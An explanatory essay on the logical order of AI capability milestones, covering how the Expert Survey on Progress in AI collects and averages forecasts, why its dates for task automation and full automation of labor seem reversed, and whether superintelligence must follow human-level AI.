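# The logical order of AI milestones, and forecasts that break it

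## The milestones and how forecasts of them are collected

In the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the combined forecast of AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2098.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey, gives both dates. They are odd because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at all the tasks should seemingly beat them at all the jobs too. Whether the dates contradict each other depends on exactly what the respondents read and how their separate guesses were combined into two dates.

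AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run ESPAI four times: in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the last round only in September 2026. For that round, Portfolio reports, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Either bias could move both dates, but would explain little of the gap between them, because AI Impacts put the two questions to random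 parts of the same pool.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the method, covering the 2023 round. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the other rounds are very similar, so the 2023 procedure is a reasonable guide to how the forecasts of 2042 and 2098 were obtained.

### Tasks, occupations and everything at once

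A milestone is a defined level of AI capability whose date of arrival someone forecasts. ESPAI has milestones of three sizes.

The smallest milestone is a single task. The 2023 survey had 39 of these, and each respondent forecast four. A task counts as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The standard of success varies a lot between tasks. For laundry, the machine has to fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. For the Putnam mathematics competition, it has to match the best human entrants. A history essay only has to earn a high grade in high school.

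The next milestones concern single occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Each is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The two largest milestones cover all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), every occupation has to be fully automatable. AI Impacts takes this to mean that machines "could be built to carry out the task" in any occupation, again with better results and at a lower cost than a person. The definitions differ mainly in their unit, task or occupation, and in whether machines "can" do the work or "could be built" to do it.

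Both come with the same qualifications, which readers can easily miss when a newspaper prints only the year. "Unaided" excludes a system that needs a person to check its work or step in when it fails. "Better and more cheaply" requires both, so a robot surgeon that gets excellent results but costs ten times as much as a human surgeon does not count.

Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If machines could operate on patients better and more cheaply than surgeons, but the law kept human surgeons in every hospital for another thirty years, surgery would count as fully automatable from the start of that period. A forecast of 2098 for FAOL therefore doesn't predict when people will stop working, which could happen much later or never.

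Finally, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any aspect of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Courts want human jurors, however well a program might weigh the evidence. Without this exclusion, a single such role could prevent either milestone from ever being reached. The exclusion rarely removes a whole job. Nursing still counts, for instance, except for the part of its value that depends on the nurse being a person.

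### Who answered which question

Nobody in the 2023 survey forecast both HLMI and FAOL. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question. Chance decided who got which, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions about AI, give or take sampling noise. The groups were of unequal size, and the questions around the two milestones differed as well:

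| | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whose answers entered the 2023 forecast | 1,714 | 774 |
| Stated assumption | Human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Questions leading up to it | No occupation questions | Four named occupations, then one of the last jobs to be automated |
| Years offered to those who had to give probabilities | 10, 20 and 40 years ahead | 10, 20 and 50 years ahead |

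Grace and colleagues say that the 40 in the last row entered an earlier survey by mistake, and that they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

The lead-up to FAOL deserves a closer look. A respondent in that group first gave dates for the truck driver, the surgeon, the salesperson and the AI researcher. Then came a request to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and to date that one too. Only after this did the respondent reach FAOL itself. So everyone who forecast FAOL had just spent a minute or two on the hardest job they could think of. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same study, sorted the jobs that people wrote in. The largest category was "Computer and Mathematical" work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with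 56. (AI researchers, in other words, often picked jobs not far from their own.)

The split into two groups also limits what the survey can show about any individual. AI Impacts checks whether each person's answers about a single milestone are consistent. For example, no one can coherently give a 40% chance by one year and 30% by a later one, because a milestone that has arrived by the first year has also arrived by the second. In 2023 the team threw out 555 of 17,793 answers, from 206 participants, for this reason. It could not run the same check between HLMI and FAOL, because no respondent had given a date for both. The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is therefore between two groups of people, and the survey doesn't show whether any one researcher would give both dates.

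### From three numbers to a date

A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will be reached can give a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each year. The curve starts near zero and never falls. It rises steeply if the forecaster is confident about the timing and slowly if not.

AI Impacts collects three points on each respondent's probability curve, each a pair of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years wording and estimate the probabilities for given years. Each person keeps the same wording throughout the survey. In principle both wordings sample the same curve, but in practice the fixed-years wording produces later forecasts.

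Take an invented respondent, Ines, who works on computer vision and opens the survey in October 2023. Chance gives her the fixed-probabilities wording and the HLMI question. She reads the definition and the assumption about undisrupted science, and types 5, 20 and 50. She thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, an even chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. (Her numbers are ordinary ones. In the raw data that Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated, 5, 20 and 50 years are the median answers to these three questions.)

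Three points say nothing about 2033 or 2060, so the next step is to run a curve through them. ESPAI's analysts use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It begins at zero, has no upper limit, and takes two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫ u^(k−1) · e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years from now, F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. For Ines, the best fit has a shape k of about 1.58 and a scale θ of about 15.7 years. Her curve gives 9.6% after 5 years, 50.4% after 20 and 89.4% after 50, which is close to, but not exactly, what she typed. It also gives probabilities for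 years she didn't mention, such as about 24% after 10 years and 82% after 40. If she had been assigned the fixed-years wording instead, and been perfectly consistent, she would have typed 24%, 50% and 82%.

Ines's answers are easy to fit. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but in general not through three, and Adamczewski found that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. When the gamma curve cannot reach all three points, the fitting rule tends to match two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One real respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years out, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve cannot explain the gap of decades between HLMI and FAOL.

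The last step is to combine everyone's curves into what AI Impacts calls the aggregate forecast. For each year the analysts take the plain average of all the individual probabilities:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Suppose the survey had only three respondents. Ines gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. A second person thinks it is almost here and gives it 95%, while a third doubts that it will come this century and gives it 2%. The average for 2043 is 49%, so the even-odds date falls just after 2043. In the real survey, the analysts averaged 1,714 individual probability curves, pooling both wordings, and the result crossed 50% in 2047.

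Averaging the years people gave lets a few extreme answers dominate the result, because some respondents answer "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years. Among people asked when HLMI would be 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because even the most doubtful respondent can only contribute a zero.

An even-odds date is the year in which the mean of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%. It is not the date the typical respondent gave, and there may be no respondent who thinks the odds for that year are even. Adamczewski found that individual probabilities for FAOL by 2080 form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, and that the same is true for 2100. A mean of around 50% can therefore come from two groups that are each quite sure of opposite answers. If the analysts had used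 the median probability for each year instead of the mean, the curves for both milestones would start lower and finish higher. The narrow band around ESPAI's published curves shows how precisely the survey has measured the mean, not how much respondents agree. With this many respondents, the mean can be precise even when individual forecasts are decades apart.

### Platforms and markets

Discussions of AI timelines often cite forecasts from platforms such as Metaculus alongside survey dates. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can forecast a question that has written rules for how it will resolve, and can revise the forecast until the question closes. The community median is roughly the middle of the current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, so a few extreme forecasters barely affect it. Participants choose which questions to answer, and one person can forecast two related milestones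 side by side, which ESPAI's design prevents.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a milestone arrives by a stated date. A price of 40 cents then implies a probability of roughly 40%. The match is not exact because trading fees, thin trading, and the cost of tying up money for years also affect the price. The price gives most weight to whoever stakes the most, while ESPAI counts every respondent to a question equally. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, whereas AI Impacts offered its 2023 respondents $50 for taking part, whatever dates they gave.

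## When one milestone cannot come before another

If machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, they could do surgery better and more cheaply too, because surgery is an occupation. This follows from the word "every" and requires no knowledge of robots or hospitals. The date for all occupations therefore can't be earlier than the date for surgery, although the two could be the same.

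Milestone A entails milestone B if A's arrival guarantees that B has arrived. A is then the more demanding of the two. The ordering constraint is the rule that B arrives no later than A.

### From dates to probabilities

The constraint is about dates, but forecasters give probabilities. To get from one to the other, picture all the futures that a forecaster thinks possible, each with its own arrival date for A and for B. ("Never" counts as later than any date.) In every one of these futures, B arrives no later than A. So every future in which A has arrived by 2043 is also a future in which B has arrived by 2043, and B's probability by that year has to be at least as high as A's. The same goes for any year t:

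F_B(t) ≥ F_A(t)

F_A and F_B are the cumulative distributions for milestones A and B. On a graph, B's curve is never below A's.

This means B's even-odds date can be no later than A's. In the year A's curve first reaches 50%, B's curve is at 50% or higher, so it reached 50% that year or earlier. The same reasoning applies to the 10% dates, the 90% dates and all other quantiles (a quantile is the year in which a curve first reaches a given probability). Statisticians call this pattern first-order stochastic dominance.

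Ines, the invented respondent, gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. Machines that beat people at every task can fold laundry, so her dates for ESPAI's laundry task can be the same or earlier, but not later. If she didn't reach 50% on laundry until 2050, she would be giving some probability to futures in which machines do every task better than people but can't fold laundry.

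She could also lose money this way. Say she gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 and laundry 40%. At those odds she would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if HLMI arrives by 2043, and she would sell for 40 cents a contract that pays a dollar if laundry does. If neither milestone arrives, she loses 10 cents. If both arrive, she collects a dollar and pays a dollar, so she still loses 10 cents. If only laundry arrives, she loses $1.10. She loses money in every possible future, which is the usual argument for calling such forecasts incoherent.

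### What survives averaging

The constraint also applies to ESPAI's headline dates, which come from averages over hundreds of people, because averaging preserves it. If each person's probability for B is at least as high as their probability for A, the mean probability for B is at least as high as the mean for A.

The median also keeps the order. Replacing each person's probability for A by 2050 with their probability for B by 2050 lowers none of the numbers, so it can't lower the median. The same is true of any method of combining forecasts in which raising one person's probability never lowers the result.

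Adamczewski notes that the median of people's probabilities gives the same curve as the median of their years. He thinks this is probably a theorem, though he hasn't written down a proof. The proof is short when the number of respondents is odd. The median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 30% by 2050. Those are the same people whose 30% date is 2050 or earlier, so this is also exactly when the median 30% date is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of respondents, the usual median is halfway between the two middle answers, and the midpoint in probability may not match the midpoint in years. In a sample of hundreds, the difference is usually negligible.

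The guarantee holds only if analysts combine both sets of forecasts by the same method. If they use a mean for one milestone and a median for the other, the results could come out in the wrong order even if no respondent made a mistake. The guarantee also applies to the curves fitted to people's answers, not to the three numbers each person gave, and two gamma curves can cross even when the answers behind them are in the right order. But fitting other kinds of curve barely changed ESPAI's combined forecast, so these crossings can't produce a gap of decades.

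In ESPAI, different people forecast HLMI and FAOL. But they were assigned to the two questions at random, so each group's mean curve estimates what the whole pool would have answered about that milestone. If HLMI entails FAOL, and everyone in the pool would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by every date, then the FAOL group's mean curve should be at least as high as the HLMI group's at every date, apart from sampling error.

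Sampling error is small compared with the gap between the two curves. Probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. With 774 people in one group and 1,714 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the two means is at most about 2.2 points. In the 2023 round, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve, which Adamczewski recomputed by the same method, didn't reach 20% until 2051. The gap in 2047 is therefore more than 30 points, about fourteen times the largest possible standard error.

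A reversal that large means either that some people would give answers in the wrong order if they faced both questions as ESPAI asked them, or that the groups understood the questions in a way that left the milestones no longer logically linked. If the link holds, a 30-point gap in the means requires at least 30% of the pool to have the order wrong, because one person's answers can differ by at most 100 points, with 100% for HLMI and zero for FAOL.

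An aggregate forecast can be in logical order even when some of the individual forecasts in it aren't, so its order is only weak evidence that the individuals are coherent. For example, if one respondent gives all occupations a 10% chance by 2050 and surgery 70%, and another incoherently gives all occupations 50% and surgery 30%, the means are 30% for all occupations and 50% for surgery, which is the right order.

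### "All" arrives with the last item

Machines can do all occupations from the day they can do the last one. If T₁ to Tₙ are the arrival dates for the individual occupations, then

T_all = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The latest of several dates can be much later than most of them. Suppose a respondent gives each of ESPAI's four named occupations a 50% chance of being fully automatable by 2050. The chance that all four are automatable by then is at most 50%, since the four together can't be more likely than any one of them. It is 50% if one breakthrough unlocks all four, and 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, if the four are independent. It could even be zero, if in half of the possible futures robots are good enough to drive trucks and perform surgery but software is too poor to sell or do AI research, and in the other half the reverse is true.

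Progress in one occupation tends to go with progress in others because they draw on the same chips and research, so the realistic chance of all four is between 6.25% and 50%. That chance can't reach 50% before 2050 and will probably reach it well after.

The range widens as the list grows:

| Chance of each occupation by 2050 | Lowest possible chance of all | If independent | Highest possible chance of all |
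| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 occupations at 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 4 occupations at 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 300 occupations at 99% | 0% | 5% | 99% |

Adding up each occupation's chance of not being ready gives a lower limit on the chance that all of them are ready. If four occupations each have a 10% chance of not being ready, the chance that at least one isn't ready is at most 40%, so the chance that all four are ready is at least 60%. With 300 occupations, even a 1% chance for each adds up to 300%, and the method no longer gives a lower limit above zero.

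Forecasters can therefore consistently give a late date for "all" and early dates for single items, and in surveys they often do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, reported that researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. They put even odds on AI outperforming humans in all tasks, including these two, in 45 years, around 2061.

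ESPAI's occupation questions allow a stricter check because the same person answers all of them. Each respondent gives even-odds dates for four named jobs and for one that will be, in the wording of AI Impacts (2022), "among the final ones", and then gives a date for FAOL. A coherent respondent's FAOL date is no earlier than the latest of those five dates, but it can be later by any amount. FAOL also covers all occupations, whereas the five are jobs that exist today, so a respondent who expects new and difficult kinds of work has another reason to choose a late date.

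None of this explains why FAOL should come after HLMI, though. HLMI is also a maximum, because it requires every task. If the hardest occupation delays FAOL, the hardest task should delay HLMI, and their order depends on which list contains the harder item.

### Whether an occupation is a task

Grace and colleagues suggest that people might naturally think of occupations as "complex tasks, composed of tasks". They conclude that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, or at least to be close to it.

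HLMI strictly entails FAOL if an occupation is itself a task. The list of every task then includes "work as a surgeon in this hospital for a year" as well as "close this wound", so machines that can do every task can do every job. In that case, FAOL comes no later than HLMI. ESPAI's wording gives this reading some support, since its definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines could carry out. The definition also says "could be built", which requires less than HLMI's "can" and again makes FAOL the less demanding milestone.

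But many people use "task" for a smaller piece of work with a clear end, such as closing a wound or reading a scan. A surgeon does these tasks, but she also decides which patient can wait, hands over to the night team, notices when a plan has stopped making sense, and takes responsibility when an operation goes badly. If an occupation consists of its tasks plus this coordination and responsibility, machines could beat people at every task and still be unable to replace the surgeon. Automating all occupations would then entail automating the tasks inside them, so FAOL would be the more demanding milestone, and HLMI would have to come first or at the same time.

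The direction of the constraint thus depends on the reading. If an occupation is a task, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL are an ordering violation of 56 years. If an occupation is more than its tasks, the same two dates are in the right order, and logic sets no limit to how far apart they can be. (Which reading the respondents had in mind is a question about people, and no definition can settle it.)

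The entailment from tasks to occupations is more secure than the reverse. If occupations are tasks, a milestone that covers every task also covers every occupation. The reverse has a gap because "better and more cheaply" applies to an occupation as a whole, so machines could meet that standard in every occupation while people remained better at some tasks. A robot truck that never sleeps, for example, might beat human drivers overall but be worse at reversing into a narrow yard. To close the gap, one must assume that a machine is better at a job only if it is better at each part of it. Some tasks may also belong to no occupation, such as settling a quarrel between one's own children, although the comparison with "human workers" suggests that ESPAI meant paid work. Without these assumptions, neither milestone entails the other, and either order is coherent.

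### Reversals that break no rule

Sometimes two published dates are in the wrong order even though A really does entail B and the forecaster has made no mistake. The most surprising cases involve conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster divides the future of surgery and of all occupations like this:

| Probability | Surgery (B) | All occupations (A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2034 | 2035 |
| 80% | 2060 | Never |
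| 10% | Never | Never |

In every row, surgery comes before all occupations or neither arrives, so the forecast is coherent. Suppose someone then asks for the median date of each milestone, assuming it arrives. All occupations arrive only in the first row, so their median is 2035. Surgery arrives in the first two rows, and the second has eight times the weight of the first, so the median for surgery is 2060. The more demanding milestone therefore has a median date 25 years earlier.

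The order reverses because the two questions rest on different assumptions. Assuming that machines will someday do all occupations leaves only the fast future, whereas assuming only that they will do surgery also leaves a slow future, which determines the median. Without these assumptions, the order is correct. The probability that machines can do surgery reaches 10% in 2034 and 90% in 2060, while the probability that they can do all occupations reaches 10% in 2035 and never goes higher. Applying the same assumption to both milestones also restores the order, since surgery arrives in 2034 in the future where machines do all occupations.

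Forecasts of the most likely year can go wrong in the same way. In the table, the most likely year for surgery is 2060, but the only year in which all occupations can arrive is 2035.

ESPAI's dates include the people who answered "never", so they don't depend on assuming arrival. But the assumption of undisrupted science, which only the HLMI question carries, creates a different mismatch. A short calculation shows how much that could explain. Suppose that HLMI entails FAOL, and that everyone gives the same probability s to science continuing undisrupted. Then

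P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ P(HLMI by 2047, if undisrupted) × s

In the 2023 round, the first probability on the right was 50% and the one on the left was under 20%. These are consistent only if s is below 40%, which means respondents would have to see a more than 60% chance that something will seriously disrupt science. Differences among respondents may well loosen this limit somewhat, but the missing assumption can hardly explain the whole gap unless researchers are very pessimistic.

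A reversal can also come from comparing forecasts made at different times. Grace and colleagues report that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. Anyone who compares the 2023 date for one milestone with the 2022 date for another might mistake a change of opinion for a contradiction.

### Which pairs the constraint covers

Many milestones that people list in order have no logical link. Researchers expect machines to drive trucks before they operate on patients, and may well be right, but a world with robot surgeons and human truckers would not be contradictory. Milestone A entails milestone B if someone who assumes A must give B a probability of 100%. If the probability can be lower, the order is only an expectation.

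Human-level AI and rapid economic growth could come in either order. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, and asked how likely it was that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. If HLMI entailed a speed-up, both answers would have to be 100%. Rapid economic growth is a further step away than faster technological improvement, since businesses would also have to put the machines to use. Growth could also take off before HLMI, with machines that do most tasks but not all, so a forecaster can consistently expect an economic boom first.

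The same is true of automated AI research and faster AI progress, which people sometimes treat as one event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so even then they considered the speed-up far from guaranteed.

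Feasibility and adoption are more closely linked. If machines are doing a job better and more cheaply than people, they can do it, so adoption entails feasibility. This holds only if both milestones use the same standard. An employer that can't find staff might install machines that are worse than people, which would not show that the job was fully automatable in ESPAI's sense. Confusing the two milestones changes the order one should expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although ESPAI told respondents to disregard adoption. Anyone who adds deployment to FAOL but not to HLMI has good reason to date FAOL later.

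If machines can do 99% of tasks, they can also do 90% of them, so the 99% milestone cannot come before the 90% one. This holds only if both figures refer to the same list of tasks, counted in the same way. If one forecaster counts tasks and another weights them by hours worked, machines that can do 99% of tasks by one measure may be able to do less than 90% by the other.

The table sorts these pairs, with the more demanding milestone first wherever there is an entailment:

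| Pair | Relation | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of tasks, 90% of tasks | Strict entailment | Same list of tasks, weighted in the same way |
| All occupations, one named occupation | Strict entailment | "All" includes the one |
| Every task, one task that people do for work | Strict entailment | "Every" includes the one |
| Adoption, feasibility | Strict entailment | Same standard of "better and more cheaply" for both |
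| HLMI, FAOL | Entailment under one reading | An occupation is itself a task |
| FAOL, HLMI | Entailment under one reading | An occupation is its tasks plus more, every task belongs to some occupation, and machines have to beat people at each task |
| Superintelligence, human-level AI | Entailment under one reading | Superintelligence means surpassing people in every field |
| Surgeon, truck driver | Mere expectation | Neither job contains the other |
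| Human-level AI, rapid economic growth | Mere expectation | Growth also depends on adoption, and could speed up earlier |
| Automated AI research, much faster AI progress | Mere expectation | Other bottlenecks could hold progress back |

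## Whether superintelligence must come after human-level AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans. Under the best-known definitions, it can only follow human-level AI. But the order depends on which fields each milestone covers, so a forecaster who defines superintelligence by a few decisive fields can coherently expect it to come first.

### Definitions that fix the order

In an early definition from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses a newer version, in which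 superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Take Bostrom's older wording, and let human-level AI mean AI that does at least as well as a typical person in most fields. Write m for the machine's ability in a given field, b for the best human's and h for a typical human's. A superintelligent machine has m > b in practically every field. The best human is at least as good as a typical one, so in all those fields

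m > b ≥ h

Practically every field is more than most fields, so superintelligence guarantees human-level AI. Human-level AI therefore arrives no later.

Superintelligence could arrive at the same time as human-level AI. This would happen if the first system to match typical people in most fields also far exceeded the best people in practically all of them.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A general system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the scale's two higher levels, one at the 99th percentile and a "Superhuman" level that exceeds all humans. Any system at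 the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th, so reaching one level entails reaching those below it.

The scale has separate columns for narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the top row, which lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. The general column of that row lists artificial superintelligence as "not yet achieved". A program can be superhuman at chess without having general ability, so the order holds only within the general column.

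Other definitions make the order even more obvious. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's definitions of "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. If intelligence is a single scale, no machine can reach the second level without passing the first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey paper, defines superintelligence as an HLMI that recursively improves itself, so a superintelligence that isn't an HLMI is impossible by definition.

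### What uneven ability does to the dates

Machines don't improve at the same rate in every field. Suppose, with invented dates, that they reach the two standards as follows:

| Field | As good as a typical person | Far better than the best person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 2023 | 2029 |
| Mathematics | 2024 | 2027 |
| Household repairs | 2041 | 2044 |

If both milestones cover all three fields, human-level AI arrives in 2041 and superintelligence in 2044. The delay is only three years because household repairs are the last field to reach each level, and by 2041 machines have long been far better than anyone at the other two. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect something similar in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They argue that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

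Unevenness can therefore shorten the delay without reversing the order. The order reverses if someone drops household repairs from the definition of superintelligence but keeps them in that of human-level AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2029, twelve years before human-level AI, even though the dates in the table have not changed.

There are good reasons to define superintelligence this way. A government worried about cyberattacks or new weapons needs to know when machines will far exceed people in the relevant fields, and it matters little whether the same machines can do plumbing.

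### The evidence for superiority in some fields first

The profile of AI in 2026 looks somewhat like the invented one. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch. Many of the manuscripts come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. AI also helped translate a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

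*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI beats the expert baseline on graduate-level science questions, but that people outperform robots at physical household tasks. ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to beat people at both.

Robotics alone is a weak counterexample to the usual order, because most definitions of superintelligence cover only intellectual work. But machines have gaps in intellectual work too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that kept failing at a chess endgame task. The model had already loaded chess software and could have written code to check whether its proposed positions were valid, but it didn't. The paper attributes this to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course. People who are worse than a machine at each step of a long task may still finish it more reliably, because they notice mistakes and recover from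 them.

A machine that can't notice its own mistakes is below human level in an important respect, but it also isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because it isn't far better than people in practically every field. Uneven ability therefore gives no reason to doubt that his definition of superintelligence entails human-level ability. However, it makes a different outcome more plausible, in which machines become decisively superior in a few fields well before they match people in the rest.

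*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect the most capable AI to have the same range of abilities as people. It proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they learn important new tasks, including tasks people can't do. A system could be superhuman by this measure and still be unable to do many things that people do, because nobody has trained it to do them.

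One reply is that the reversed order might not last long. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design still better machines. If the decisive field is AI research, machines could soon fix their own weaknesses. This argument is more convincing for software than for robots, which someone also has to build and sell at a price below a human wage. Even a short reversal would break the ordering constraint, which has no minimum delay.

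### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how very advanced AI could arrive without anything like an artificial person. It describes AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a task. Its main example is a translation system that might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but use it only to translate. Other services would carry out the steps of AI research, including the development of new services. In Drexler's account, agents that pursue their own goals are optional products of this process, and superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent-level agents.

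If human-level AI means a single agent that can do what a person does, this account reverses the usual order. A company could have superhuman services for engineering, law and medicine without ever combining them into such an agent.

But ESPAI's definition of HLMI refers to "machines" and doesn't require one system to do everything, so a large enough collection of services would count. Drexler's full name for his model is "comprehensive AI services", and in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI. A comprehensive set of superhuman services would do every task better than people, so it would meet ESPAI's definition if the services were also cheap enough. His model therefore allows superintelligent capabilities to come before human-like agents, but it doesn't allow superhuman performance at everything to come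 before human-level performance at everything.

Drexler revisited the model four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought it fitted reality quite well, although large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The fit is debatable on one point, because a single language model can translate, write code and prove theorems, instead of each job having its own service. This generality makes it a little less likely that superhuman ability will stay confined to a few fields.

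### Which definitions keep the order

Whether a definition of superintelligence guarantees that it comes after human-level AI also depends on which human-level milestone is used. HLMI is unusually demanding because it requires machines to do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than human workers. A machine that outthinks every scientist but costs a million dollars an hour to run could be a superintelligence, and HLMI might still be decades away.

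| Superintelligence means | Entails typical human ability in most cognitive fields? | Entails HLMI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far surpassing every person in all intellectual activities (Good) | Yes | No: physical work and cost |
| Far exceeding the best people in practically every field (Bostrom) | Yes | No: remaining exceptions and cost |
| Beating all humans at most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | No: physical work, exceptions and cost |
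| Beating large groups of experts at virtually all tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Yes | No: remaining exceptions and cost |
| An HLMI that recursively improves itself (*Forecasting Transformative AI*) | Yes | Yes, if HLMI has ESPAI's meaning |
| Far exceeding people in a few decisive fields | No | No |

Under Bostrom's definition, then, superintelligence can't come before human-level AI in the ordinary sense, but it can come before HLMI. To restore the usual order, a forecaster has to assume that a superintelligence would quickly become cheap and learn whatever it still couldn't do. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about technology and doesn't follow from the definitions.

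### Surveys that ask for a delay

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. Their HLMI was less demanding than the later ESPAI version, since it only had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". After asking when it would arrive, they told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years "thereafter".

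The median answers were 10% and 75%. For the 30-year question, the median was 90% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among a sample of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The order holds under these two definitions because a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions can do that work at least as well as a typical human.

ESPAI copied the form of the question but used its own definition of HLMI. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. Between 213 and 371 people answered each time. Their answers varied widely. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the middle half of the answers to the two-year question in 2016 ranged from 1% to 25%.

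The stability of the expected delay is a bit surprising, because the aggregate HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If the delay stayed the same, the implied date for superintelligence must have moved earlier too, although AI Impacts never asked for that date.

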